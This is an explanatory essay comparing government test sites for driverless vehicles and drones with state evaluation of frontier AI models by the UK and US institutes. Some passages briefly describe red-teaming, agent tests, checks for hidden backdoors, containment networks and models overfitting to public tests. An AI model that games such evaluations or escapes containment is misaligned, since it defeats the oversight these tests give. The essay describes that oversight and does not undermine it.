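# Government test facilities for autonomous systems as precedents for state evaluation of AI models

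## What government test facilities do and how their influence can be compared

A government test facility for autonomous systems is a place or programme where a public body tests machines that act without a person steering them, or lets their makers test them under supervision. Governments have had such facilities for self-driving vehicles, drones and robots for some years. Since November 2023, when the United Kingdom launched an institute for the purpose, a few governments have also tested frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The older facilities are an obvious source of guidance for the newer ones because they have a record of whether companies used them and whether regulators acted on the data. Interpreting that record requires some knowledge of what each kind of facility is for and what legal effect its results have.

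### Proving grounds, robotics test centres and sandboxes

A proving ground is a closed site, with built roads or obstacles, where engineers test vehicles away from the public. A typical feature is a mock crossroads where a dummy pedestrian slides into the path of a driverless car. The US government designated ten sites as proving grounds in 2017. A robotics test centre is a laboratory or field site with standard equipment for measuring what robots can do and how safely. The equipment can be as simple as a lane of uneven wooden blocks that robots are timed crossing. Every robot crosses the same blocks so that the results can be compared.

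A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator lets a company operate outside the normal rules, within limits, and learns from it. British drone operators, for example, get permission to fly in exchange for data. A sandbox need not have a physical site. The European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023) distinguishes sandboxes from testbeds by their link to regulation. In a sandbox, the authority may relax or suspend a rule for a limited time and scope, and may advise participants on how the law applies to their product. A testbed is a dedicated environment for trying out technology, with no direct link to regulation. Proving grounds and robotics test centres are testbeds in this sense, so testing at one can give a company excellent data but does not change its legal position.

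The sandbox has spread more widely than any other form of test facility. EPRS's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists examples in transport, energy, telecommunications, health and finance. In finance, studies suggest that sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and raised investment in start-ups. Under the EU AI Act's *Measures in Support of Innovation*, every member state must have at least one AI sandbox, in which companies can develop, train and test a system under an authority's control. But sandboxes differ greatly in what they offer. Some supply equipment, some let a firm work without a licence, and some give only legal advice.

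### The bodies that test frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In an early statement of its approach, the AI Safety Institute (2024) gave itself three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems before and after release, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers.

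The evaluations take several forms. Automated question sets test a model's abilities in a field broadly but not deeply. Experts then red-team the model, which means trying to draw out harmful abilities and break its safeguards. Uplift studies assess how much more a person with bad intentions could do with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. In agent tests, the model gets tools and a longer task to carry out partly on its own.

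The institute described itself as "not a regulator", declined to call any system safe, and left release decisions to developers. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it aims to publish only some of its results.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement institute. By late October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with the federal government's new preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes this change in terminology. Most of the center's published work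 carries the older name, CAISI.

The American centre has a wider remit than the British one. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents the United States in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

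### Four jobs, and how they conflict

Such bodies may do any of four jobs, one of which is to help companies develop products. A UK government paper on how regulators can support innovators describes live trials as a safe space in which a business finds out whether a novel product is viable before the product fully enters the market. Similarly, the UK government says that UK AISI helps developers find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used.

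Test facilities also give regulators the evidence they need to write sensible rules. One example is DualChem, a benchmark (a standardised test for AI) that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI. It consists of 600 dual-use chemistry questions, meaning that their answers could serve good or bad ends. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dual-use. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that analysing the results and deciding policy had to remain with the government.

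To check compliance, a tester measures a product against an existing requirement and reports whether it passes. A facility can contain dangerous trials even where no requirement exists. It needs only a barrier, such as a fence around the test track or, for an AI model, a computer network the model cannot get out of. The AI Security Institute announced in October 2026 that it had tightened the security of its frontier evaluations and had more to do.

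One facility often does several of these jobs. They conflict because a company will show an unfinished product and its flaws to someone who is there to help, but has a strong incentive to show an inspector only what the law requires.

The drone test sites of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had a milder version of this trouble. Congress wanted industry to have somewhere to try out complex operations, such as flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the pilot cannot see the drone. The FAA also wanted data for its own decisions. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted seven sites and about 15,000 test flights since 2015, so the sites were clearly useful to some users. But the FAA had no plan for analysing the data, and it told the public little about how the research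 informed its policy. Officials said they worried about seeming to promote the sites and about exposing users' proprietary information, both natural concerns for a regulator that also hosts tests. Of the 18 site users GAO interviewed, 13 said that public information about the research was limited. The FAA wrote an analysis plan in September 2020 and improved its website, and GAO closed both of its recommendations, though this does not show that the flights changed a rule.

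CAISI's duties conflict more sharply, because it both tests American models and argues to foreign governments that their rules for those models are unnecessary. Finding that an American model is dangerous would be a success for its testing but would make that argument awkward.

### One test result under five arrangements

Suppose a company builds a small driverless delivery van. Engineers at a proving ground send a child-sized dummy into its path 100 times, and the van stops in time 97 times. Suppose also that the safety rule, where there is one, requires 95 successful stops.

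Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets the rules and the state checks afterwards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates American car safety this way. It issues no approvals, though it has run compliance tests since 1968. Its safety standards set a minimum level of performance, and the maker must certify that the vehicle reaches it. NHTSA (2020) restated in a notice that the official test procedures govern the agency's own checks. So the van's maker signs a declaration, keeps its result of 97 on file and starts selling. It faces trouble only if the agency later tests a van and counts, say, 88 stops.

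Under type approval, by contrast, an authority must approve the design, on test evidence, before anyone can sell it. The van's result of 97 stops would go to the authority, and the van could not be sold until it was approved. With 94 stops, it could not be sold at all. Type approval is not necessarily stricter in practice. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers and so has an interest in the matter, argues that American makers test to well above the requirement because the responsibility stays with them.

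A waiver is a regulator's permission for one operator to depart from a rule under stated conditions. For example, if the law requires a steering wheel and the van has none, the maker could show the regulator the van's 97 stops and get permission to run twenty vans in one suburb for a year, provided it reports every collision. A rival with an identical van must apply for its own waiver.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the van passes 97 of its 100 test runs, that score is not enough for approval, and the maker also has to account for the three failures. The maker could argue that all three happened above 30 kilometres an hour and that the van will never exceed 20 in service. A reviewer may accept that or ask for a thousand more runs at 20. A weak argument can keep the van off the road only if a law or contract required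 the safety case.

A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to measure something or how well a product must perform. It might fix the height of the dummy, the speed of the van and the number of runs, so that a buyer can compare the 97 with a competitor's 91. A standard is not binding by itself, but a city can require it in a purchasing contract, and a legislature can give it the force of law, as the United States has done for vehicle safety.

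### Four questions for comparing facilities

A comparison of test facilities should start with who pays for them. Funding may come from taxpayers, the company under test, or a site host hoping to attract business. The amount also limits what a tester can attempt. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year. CAISI receives $10 million, which ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes as about an eighth of the British budget.

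Test facilities also differ in how much the tester may see. An examiner may test a product only from outside, as a customer would, or may also have its design documents, its internal workings and the maker's own test records. It also matters how much of the test the maker may see. Fenkell told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them, so Scale withheld DualChem's data. Crash tests do not carry this risk, because a car cannot memorise the test.

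Control over a tester includes the power to appoint and dismiss its leaders and to withhold its findings. In April 2026, a director of CAISI lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. According to two former officials cited by ABC News, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings will be softened to suit industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

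The remaining question is what follows from a result. The possible answers form a scale of rising legal force:

1. **Unpublished.** The tester keeps the result, or shares it only with the developer and officials. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed claims that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on leading models.
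2. **Published advice.** Anyone can read the result and nobody has to act on it. An example is CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST made public. DeepSeek's model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it and run it.
3. **Input to a rule.** A regulator draws on results, usually from many trials, when it writes requirements for everyone. The FAA hoped to use its drone flights this way.
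4. **Condition of a permit.** One operator may not start, or may not continue, without the result. The van with no steering wheel is in this position.
5. **Condition of sale.** Nobody may sell the product without the result, as under type approval.

Unpublished results and published advice are advisory because they oblige no one to act, while conditions of a permit or sale are binding. When trial results inform a rule, they have no direct effect on the company that ran the trial, but the rule may eventually bind the whole industry. American compliance tests are harder to classify because they come after the sale, but they count as binding because a failure triggers a legal duty on the maker.

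A facility's position on the scale can also change. Hsiao reported the halt on 10 June 2026, but NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released six days later. Either the halt took time to take effect or it did not initially apply to Chinese models. By November, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

A finding's effect does not depend only on its legal force. An unpublished finding that leads a developer to repair a model before release may do more good than a public report that nobody uses. However, the effect of an unpublished finding is much harder for outsiders to confirm, and a developer that ignores such a finding breaks no law.

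### The appeal of the precedents and the main doubt

Car safety shows the appeal of the older facilities most clearly. NHTSA crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News compares this with the American approach to AI, which relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Much like the AI testers, regulators of driverless cars and drones started with a technology that had outpaced the rules and that its makers understood better than the state did. The European Commission says that in that position, lax rules leave the public exposed, while rules that are too strict or too uncertain deter investment.

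The main reason to doubt the precedent is that a car has a known job, carrying people along roads, and crashing it into a wall is a tolerable test of much of what can go wrong there. A general-purpose model can run anywhere and has no single task. It may draft a letter, repair a program and explain a chemical synthesis on the same day for users in different countries, so no test of it corresponds closely to a trial of twenty vans in one suburb.

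Financial sandboxes weaken the part of this objection that concerns location. Payment apps have no location either, and regulators have run trials of them by setting other limits. But a payment app, unlike a general-purpose AI model, has one task, so its supervisor knows roughly which failures to look for. The AI Safety Institute conceded in 2024 that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that the field had virtually no established standards of best practice. DualChem took 600 questions to cover dual-use chemistry alone, and Fenkell proposes widening the government's coverage by building a similar question set for each further domain.

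## Test sites that governments named but did not fund

Whoever pays for a test usually controls its results. Two American programmes show this, because the federal government designated their test sites but did not fund their operation. The programme for self-driving vehicles ended in 2018 without giving the government any test data. The drone programme has run since 2014 and hosted thousands of flights, but the FAA has made little direct use of its data in deciding how to open airspace to drones.

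### Ten proving grounds for self-driving vehicles

On 22 November 2016, Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx invited applications for a national network of proving grounds. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Solicitation of Proposals for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds Pilot* (2016) allowed test tracks, race tracks, city centres, highway corridors and campuses to apply. Applicants had until 19 December to submit proposals of up to 15 pages. Each site had to appoint a safety officer, who would meet the other sites' officers every quarter, and commit to sharing its approach to safety and the safety data from its tests. A department spokesperson cited by Government Technology said the programme would help data move among the sites and between them and the federal government.

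The commitment to share covered only "non-proprietary/non-confidential" safety data, and the department did not say who would decide what was confidential. A site that tested cars for a manufacturer could argue that almost everything it recorded belonged to the manufacturer. To meet the readiness criterion, a site had to serve several users or publish its data, so a site with several users could meet it without publishing anything. The department also offered little in return, since designation was "not an award of Federal financial assistance". Confidentiality came up even in Penn State's bid, the Thomas D. Larson Pennsylvania Transportation Institute's *Application for Designation of Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds* (2016), which has a notice on its cover that it contains confidential business information.

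The department received 64 applications and took a month to choose. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) announced ten winners on 19 January 2017, Foxx's last full day in office (Eno Center for Transportation, *Key Trends and Partnerships in USDOT AV Proving Grounds*, 2017). They included an Army test centre in Maryland, a toll-road authority in North Carolina and a partnership led by Texas universities and research institutes. Some were much further along than others. GoMentum Station in California already had Honda as a partner, while the University of Wisconsin–Madison was still talking to companies and the American Center for Mobility in Michigan had not started building its test facility.

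A committee of the House of Representatives later asked the U.S. Department of Transportation whether it should name more sites. The department's reply, *Automated Vehicle Proving Grounds*, reported that none of the ten designated sites had signed the data-sharing agreement or any other agreement with the department, and none had shared test data or best practices for testing. The department had given the sites no support. It told Congress that it no longer recognised the designations, a decision it also stated in its October 2018 policy on automated vehicles, summarised in Covington's *DOT Publishes Policy Statement on Automated Vehicles* (2018).

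One of the department's reasons was that it could not justify the original choice. Foxx's announcement had not explained why these ten had beaten other highly rated applicants. Some of the ten were doing world-class research, but so were some rejected applicants, and work at other winning sites was at an early stage. This concern was fair because the title had some commercial value. Tom Banta, of the Iowa development group that held one of the designations, said that it had raised awareness of the area and helped start conversations with companies that might move there (Schmidt, 2018, *Corridor's autonomous car research 'very competitive'*).

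The department also argued that testing did not need federal help, because companies were investing tens of billions of dollars in self-driving technology and tests were under way in a dozen states that had no designated site. That was a good reason not to subsidise testing, but it did not address the network's other purpose, which was to share what the tests revealed. A company that pays for its own tests has little reason to show the results to competitors or regulators.

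Lack of money was probably not the only cause of the failure. A new administration took office the day after the announcement and inherited a programme it had not chosen. The department did not say in its report to Congress whether officials ever pressed the sites to sign the agreement. If they did not, the data may be missing as much because officials neglected the programme as because the sites were reluctant. But the programme was easy to neglect because officials had no budget to account for and no statute required them to run it. The sites also had little to lose. Dan McGehee, who directed the driving simulator at the Iowa site, told Schmidt that losing the title would have no impact.

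The department's next plan for getting data included funding. Finch Fulton, a department official, told Schmidt that it hoped to offer $60 million in grants for demonstrations of automated vehicles, with a focus on data sharing and safety. Applicants anywhere in the country could compete. A grant agreement lets an agency specify the data it wants and withhold money if the recipient does not provide them.

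### The FAA's drone test sites

The drone programme had a firmer legal basis. In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to establish six test sites. The agency chose them in December 2013, and all were operating by August 2014. In 2016 it added a seventh, New Mexico State University, on Congress's instructions. All seven hosts are public bodies. The other six are universities in Alaska, Texas and Virginia, the state of Nevada, North Dakota's commerce department and an airport in New York.

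The sites could also offer companies permission to fly. When the sites opened, the FAA approved drone flights case by case, often through a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization (COA). The sites already held COAs, so a manufacturer could lease its drone to a site and fly under the site's COA instead of waiting for its own. From 2015, a single COA let the sites fly small drones up to 200 feet almost anywhere in the country.

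The FAA did not pay the sites' running costs. The sites relied on customers' fees, state funds, research grants and commercial investment. The governing statute, in a version reproduced by CustomsMobile, required the FAA to let them accept federal funding from other agencies. Some site representatives told GAO that contracts with NASA, the US space agency, were their largest source of revenue. Companies did not have to use the sites, since they could apply to the FAA themselves or work with another certificate holder, such as a university or a military airport.

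The test sites began complaining within a year. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) counted more than 195 test flights by March 2015 and found that the sites wanted guidance on what to research. The FAA replied that it could not direct research at sites that received no federal funding, but it sent them a list of possible topics.

The test sites also signed a different kind of contract, an Other Transaction Agreement, whose terms are open to negotiation. When the FAA pays a research centre, the agreement typically requires specific research and gives the agency the data. GAO pointed out that an Other Transaction Agreement might not require anyone to share research results with the FAA, although the sites' agreements did require safety and operations data on certain flights.

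### What GAO found in 2020

For its January 2020 audit, GAO interviewed representatives of all seven sites, officials from the FAA and NASA, and 18 current or former users, including at least two from each site. It also analysed the flights the sites logged with the FAA from April 2015 to December 2018. The user interviews are the weaker evidence because GAO found some users through the sites' own recommendations, which probably favoured satisfied customers. GAO warned against generalising from the interviews.

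The log contained 14,917 flights, including 4,379 from Virginia's site. Site representatives said they had supported more than 440 public and private users. Users' projects included software to protect drones from hackers, sensors for avoiding other aircraft, and studies of whether a collision with a drone could cause a concussion. Eleven of 18 users said that a test site had significantly advanced their research.

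One insurance company wanted to inspect homes with small drones that flew over people and beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS). It worked with the Virginia site for more than a year to build a safety case. The work took dozens of experiments, including some on how to handle a drone that suddenly loses power above a house. In November 2018 the FAA allowed the company to fly these inspections in sparsely populated communities nationwide. The FAA received detailed evidence without paying for it, because the company needed that evidence to get the agency's approval.

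The FAA got much less help with decisions about drones in general. GAO found that it had used test-site data directly in only a few cases, and gave two examples. One was still a plan to consult the flight log when deciding on an application to deliver packages. In the other, the FAA had used measurements from a test-site project to develop a standard for drone noise. Those measurements came from the Alliance for System Safety of UAS through Research Excellence (ASSURE), a group of universities that the FAA pays to study drones (unmanned aircraft systems, or UAS), rather than from the flight log.

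The sites also influenced the FAA indirectly. After seeing that the sites could fly safely under certificates covering wide areas, officials felt confident granting wider areas to other drone operators. For that decision, the agency needed only a record of acceptable safety, not customers' research data.

Flights at the sites fell from 6,008 in 2016 to 3,995 in 2017 and 2,788 in 2018. FAA officials attributed the fall partly to the small-drone rule, Part 107, which took effect in August 2016. Under this rule, certified pilots could fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds without individual approval if they flew by day, below 400 feet, within sight and not over people. A company flying within these limits did not need a site's certificate.

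These figures probably exaggerate the decline, because the sites had to log only the flights they made under a COA. Some of their flights under the new rule therefore went uncounted, and the FAA lost the data from them. Some representatives and users said the remaining projects were more complex. North Dakota's total fell from 1,595 flights in 2016 to 199 in 2018, while Alaska's rose from 309 to 410. Even so, the rule removed one of the main reasons to hire a site.

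The sites still needed the FAA's permission for more ambitious flights, and they complained that it came slowly. Some representatives told GAO that one request for a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight had taken three years. The FAA called that an outlier and said such waivers usually took 90 days or less. Delays cost the sites money, because quick access to airspace was a large part of what they sold.

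### Why the FAA could not order research without paying

FAA officials told GAO that the Anti-Deficiency Act limited what they could ask of the sites. The act forbids federal agencies to spend or commit money that Congress has not appropriated. With narrow exceptions, it also forbids them to accept free services, which they could otherwise use to get around their budgets.

Suppose the FAA wants to know how often drones lose radio contact with their pilots in heavy rain. Finding out might take 200 flights, with a crew and instruments, and the FAA has no money set aside to pay a test site for them. According to the officials, the Act prevented the FAA from ordering a site to do this work for free.

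Suppose a manufacturer has already paid the site for those 200 flights. The officials said that the Act also kept them from obtaining research data without compensation, except for the operations and safety data that the site had to report under its COA. From that data, the FAA might learn that 12 of the 200 flights lost contact, at what time of day, and with which type of drone. It would not receive the manufacturer's own measurements, which might explain why the 12 flights lost contact.

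GAO reported this account of the law without ruling on it. After seeing a draft of the audit, the FAA objected that it could not make sites hand over private customers' data beyond what their certificates and agreements required. GAO then reworded its recommendation to cover only data the FAA had the authority to request.

Customers' ownership of their test results is another obstacle. The National Academy of Public Administration's *FAA UAS and AAM Integration* (2025) explains that the FAA owns the results of projects it funds, but private customers own the results of tests they pay for at a site. Nondisclosure agreements often protect this private work. The version of the statute on CustomsMobile also required site operators to protect private users' proprietary technology and sensitive data.

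Some customers did not want anyone to know they had used a site, according to GAO. FAA staff compiled an annual fact book that linked the sites' research to the agency's plans for drones, but kept it internal, partly because customers might consider some of its contents proprietary. Officials also did not intend to publish their final report to Congress on the programme.

The FAA made little use of the data it did have, and neither the law nor confidentiality explains why. In 2016 it planned to analyse the flight log for trends and share the results by September, but three years later it still had no plan for the analysis. The log recorded accidents and lost radio links, which analysts could have compared with the type of drone and the time of day to see which flights were riskiest. Staff at three sites were also collecting potentially useful data that the FAA was not gathering. More money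 would have let the agency commission research, but it could have analysed its own log without extra funding.

### What the FAA gets when it pays

In 2019 Congress appropriated $6 million to match what companies spent on testing at the sites. The funds went to the companies. A company would propose a project on a topic that interested the FAA, such as avoiding other aircraft, and agree to carry it out at one of the test sites. The company and the FAA shared the cost, which was around $1 million for a typical one-year project, and the company gave its results and datasets directly to the FAA. This arrangement dealt with the ownership problem because the FAA had a contract with the company that owned the data.

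The National Academy of Public Administration counted 35 contracts with 27 companies over five rounds of funding. In the first four rounds, North Dakota's site, which had lost many flights after 2016, hosted nine projects, more than any other site. Nobody had to publish the results, and only 3 of the 12 projects from the first two rounds led to a public report. All 17 projects from the next two rounds did. Reports from the fifth round had not come out by April 2025.

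NASA had already shown that the sites would take direction from an agency that paid them. It hired six of them to help develop a traffic system for small, low-flying drones and set technical goals for each of four stages. The third stage, for example, tested technology for keeping two drones a safe distance apart over moderately populated areas. According to GAO, the first three stages involved about 35 industry partners. NASA planned to pass the results to the FAA.

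The FAA spends far more on ASSURE. In fiscal year 2023, the alliance received about $86.1 million, of which $8.4 million paid for management and the rest for 60 research projects. Participating universities must also contribute. The FAA can specify the research it wants, and the universities bid for all or part of a project, sometimes with companies as partners. The FAA receives the reports and datasets, and ASSURE must also publish its findings, even when it has nondisclosure agreements with companies.

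The Alaska and New Mexico test sites are also members of ASSURE. A drone maker that pays the University of Alaska Fairbanks for tests at its site owns the results, but when the FAA funds the same university through ASSURE, anyone can read the findings. The comparison is imperfect because ASSURE projects are designed to answer research questions, while a company's prototype tests may produce little that would interest anyone else. Still, whether the university must publish depends on who commissioned the work and on what terms.

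Research can be slow even when it is funded. The Academy found that the FAA generally waited two to three years between working out what it needed to know and receiving the completed research. Faculty members and graduate students often left ASSURE projects partway through. The alliance also cannot replace the test sites, because a manufacturer with a new drone still needs somewhere to fly it.

### The sites since 2020

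After the audit, the FAA wrote a plan that called for analysts to ask, among other questions, whether the test-site data supported any new steps towards allowing complex drone flights. GAO judged that the agency should now be better able to use the data to develop standards.

In 2024 Congress ordered a broader review of the FAA's drone research, and the National Academy of Public Administration carried it out. Its team interviewed about 130 people but did not have time to reach some companies or to check some of its information with the FAA. The review found that the sites still received no operating money from the FAA and that their income was unpredictable, so they hesitated to hire staff or make capital investments. They had room for more customers but were competing with one another, with NASA and military ranges where companies need no FAA certificate, and with foreign sites where testing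 can be cheaper and quicker.

The sites also wanted the FAA to be clearer about what data it needed, much as they had in 2015. The agency still had limited ability to direct their work because it was not paying for it. The 2024 law instructed the FAA to make sure the sites knew what data to collect and how to remove identifying details, so that the data could reach the agency more easily. This may reassure companies that worry about confidentiality, but it does not fund research.

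The Academy concluded that the FAA's research partners were meeting the agency's requests adequately overall. It named ASSURE and BEYOND as partners, but not the test sites. BEYOND is an unfunded programme whose participants report data while working with the FAA to get permission for BVLOS flights. The Academy recommended that the FAA ask Congress for regular funding for the test sites, which it said would lower prices for customers and help the sites keep their experts.

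That funding would make the sites more secure, but manufacturers would still own the results of tests they had paid for unless the FAA made sharing data with it a condition of using a subsidised site. If the condition were too strict, customers could go to a NASA range or a foreign site instead. The FAA might get more useful data by setting aside part of the money for research it chooses itself, as it does with ASSURE.

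In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation named the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma and the Indiana Economic Development Corporation as hosts of two more test sites in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Duffy & FAA Administrator Bedford Announce Two New Designated Sites* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the new sites would help "gather critical data", but the department announced no operating money for them. They bring the total to nine, the most the statute allows, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49—Transportation*.

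The FAA's *UAS Test Site Program* says companies can apply for matching funds to test at any of the nine sites. The 2024 law allows up to $6 million a year for this, shared equally among the sites, or less than $700,000 each. The sites will also need other customers, who may become harder to find. A rule the department proposed in August 2025 would greatly expand drone flights beyond visual line of sight, and it could reduce demand for the sites' certificates, as the small-drone rule did in 2016.

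## Drone trials in which permission to fly is exchanged for data

A regulator with no money for research can offer drone companies permission for flights that its rules otherwise forbid, and ask for data in return. The FAA did this in the Integration Pilot Program, which ran from 2017 to 2020, and again in its successor, BEYOND. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has collected data on similar terms since October 2024. Both regulators persuaded companies to fly and report, but found it harder to turn the reports into rules. The CAA did so sooner than the FAA, though on a much smaller scale and in documents with less legal force.

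### How the exchange works

Suppose a company wants to inspect a pipeline by drone. Under Part 107, the American rule for small drones, the pilot must keep the drone in sight, so a crew would have to drive along the pipeline and relaunch it every mile or so. The company saves money only if the drone can cover a long stretch in one flight.

The applicant first describes the flight to the regulator and argues that it would be safe. The University of Alaska Fairbanks did this for flights along the trans-Alaska pipeline. According to the FAA's *IPP Final Report* (2021), the university's team used ground radars and sensors on the drone to detect other aircraft. It started with a remote five-mile stretch and planned to fly longer distances later.

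The regulator then grants a limited permission. In the United States this is usually a waiver of part of the small-drone rule. Operators that the rule does not cover, such as delivery companies, need an exemption or an air carrier certificate. In the British sandbox, the CAA can set aside a block of airspace for the trial, called a temporary reserved area.

Operators give the FAA data in exchange for permission to fly, and the FAA does not pay them for it. The agency makes reporting a condition of the waiver, exemption or certificate, according to its *Supporting Statement A*, a filing that justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office. Operators report their flights every month. They file a separate report for problems too minor to count as accidents or incidents, such as a drone straying outside its permitted area.

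These terms avoid much of the legal difficulty that the FAA described at its test sites, because operators must supply the data to get permission to fly. BEYOND's participants also sign agreements under a statute that lets the FAA use the services of consenting organisations "with or without reimbursement".

In the last step, the regulator uses what it has learned to write a rule for everyone, and operators no longer need the waiver. The FAA calls this an "operations first" approach. Operators get permission to fly immediately, but the waiver binds only them, and the FAA has no duty to analyse their reports or to change a rule by a certain date.

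The exchange also produces data fastest on the flights that worry the regulator least. The FAA found that it approved flights faster when operators began with what was immediately viable, and it advised them to start with low-risk proposals, which is sensible for safety.

### The Integration Pilot Program

A presidential memorandum created the programme in October 2017. In May 2018 the FAA selected ten lead participants, mostly state, local and tribal governments, which brought in companies as partners. One of the ten, a mosquito control district in Florida, later withdrew because of funding constraints, as trials require money for drones and crews even if the waiver is free.

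The other nine and their partners made more than 21,000 flights by 25 October 2020, without injuring anyone or damaging property. At a hospital campus in Raleigh, North Carolina, UPS Flight Forward and the drone company Matternet flew medical specimens from a surgery centre to the laboratory, which cut the average delivery time from an hour to three minutes. Police in Chula Vista, California, sent drones ahead of officers to emergency calls, and in 986 cases found that they did not need to send a patrol. UPS Flight Forward and Wing, another delivery company, received the first two air carrier certificates for drone deliveries.

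These trials provided better evidence of drones' usefulness than of how to regulate difficult flights. In 2019, 62% of the programme's flights took place under the small-drone rule without a waiver, so a certified pilot could have made them outside the programme. Only 29% included an advanced operation, such as flying over people or beyond visual line of sight. By the end, no operator had found a complete solution for flying beyond visual line of sight. Participants considered the available radars and collision-avoidance systems too expensive to use widely.

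The FAA learned enough to change some of its own procedures. In October 2019 it adopted an internal policy for assessing the risks of drone flights and tried it out on the programme's operations. It also developed measures for testing whether mobile phone networks could carry a pilot's commands reliably, and began a database of drone noise with measurements from a ranch in the Choctaw Nation of Oklahoma. It concluded that case-by-case waivers were cumbersome for everyone and that it should replace them with certification and revised regulations. It admitted that it needed a more focused way of collecting data.

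An April 2022 audit by the Transportation Department's Inspector General was more critical. The auditors credited the FAA with progress but found that the results had not fully met the expectations of industry and participants. Problems with planning, data requirements and the agency's organisation had hindered the programme. FAA offices had trouble coordinating with one another, and staff turnover frustrated participants. The auditors thought that BEYOND, which had by then been running for 18 months, still had some of the same problems. The FAA accepted all six recommendations.

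### BEYOND and its shortage of flights without observers

BEYOND began in October 2020 and aimed to move drone flights from waivers to established rules. It had eight lead participants when the Inspector General audited it. Its first phase included 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*.

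The Inspector General's second audit, of 30 June 2025, confirmed that the FAA had become much more willing to allow flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The FAA's approvals of BVLOS operations rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports that the FAA had issued only 190 BVLOS waivers, to 134 operators, by October 2024, so these approvals cannot all be separate waivers. The average wait for an air carrier certificate also fell, from two and a half years to between six and eight months.

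However, almost all of BEYOND's BVLOS flights relied on visual observers, people on the ground who watch for other aircraft when the pilot cannot. The auditors counted more than 44,000 BVLOS flights, slightly fewer than the total for the whole first phase, and found that fewer than 763 of them, about 2%, had no observer. A company that has to post observers along a power line loses much of the saving from using a drone. A flight with an observer also gives the regulator only weak evidence of whether the drone could have avoided a helicopter by itself.

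The FAA had anticipated this and set each participant a target of completing eight BVLOS flights without an observer in one month and then increasing the number. Three of the eight participants partly met the target, and only one went on to fly this way at scale. As a group, participants met only one of the programme's six operational targets. Four said that the targets did not suit their aims, and all eight blamed technological problems and the lack of a traffic management system for drones. Two participants made 95% of the BVLOS flights, so the flights were much less varied than one might expect from the large total.

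Even the figure of 763 is uncertain. The FAA's records showed one operator flying with observers, but the operator told the auditors that it had flown without them. Unmanned Airspace does not identify the operator's programme, so it is unclear whether the error affects BEYOND's total. The FAA and a lead participant also had different flight counts for the same company, and the auditors found operators listed under the wrong programme. Staff were entering some of the data by hand, which made such mistakes more likely.

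The Inspector General's most serious finding about the exchange was that the FAA was "not using comprehensive data to inform rulemaking". Several offices held flight data, but nobody had combined them, so analysts could not search for patterns across programmes. The FAA's confidentiality rules may have made this harder. The agency says in its filing that only staff of its drone integration office can open participants' folders directly. Other offices can generally get the data only on request, after the integration office has removed faulty records and operators' names. This protects trade secrets, but it means that staff who write rules have to know which data to request.

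The FAA asked its rulemaking team what data it needed, and the team sometimes wanted less than the programme was collecting. When the team decided that it no longer needed data on the social and economic benefits of drones, the FAA stopped gathering them, even though collecting them was one of BEYOND's stated goals. The integration office, the rulemaking team and the team that handles exemptions also agreed that operators could report monthly totals instead of listing every flight.

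Monthly totals save operators work but limit what anyone can learn. Suppose a company flies 400 times in a month and its drones lose their radio link on three flights. The FAA receives the total and a report on each of the three failures. If all three happened in strong wind, the wind may have caused them, or it may have been windy all month. To tell the difference, an analyst would need to know the wind speed on the other 397 flights.

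The FAA agreed to all seven of the audit's recommendations and planned to carry them out by 31 May 2026. The recommendations included putting all BVLOS flight data in one searchable place, checking the data more reliably, and telling participants how the agency was using their data to make policy.

### The American rule for flights beyond line of sight

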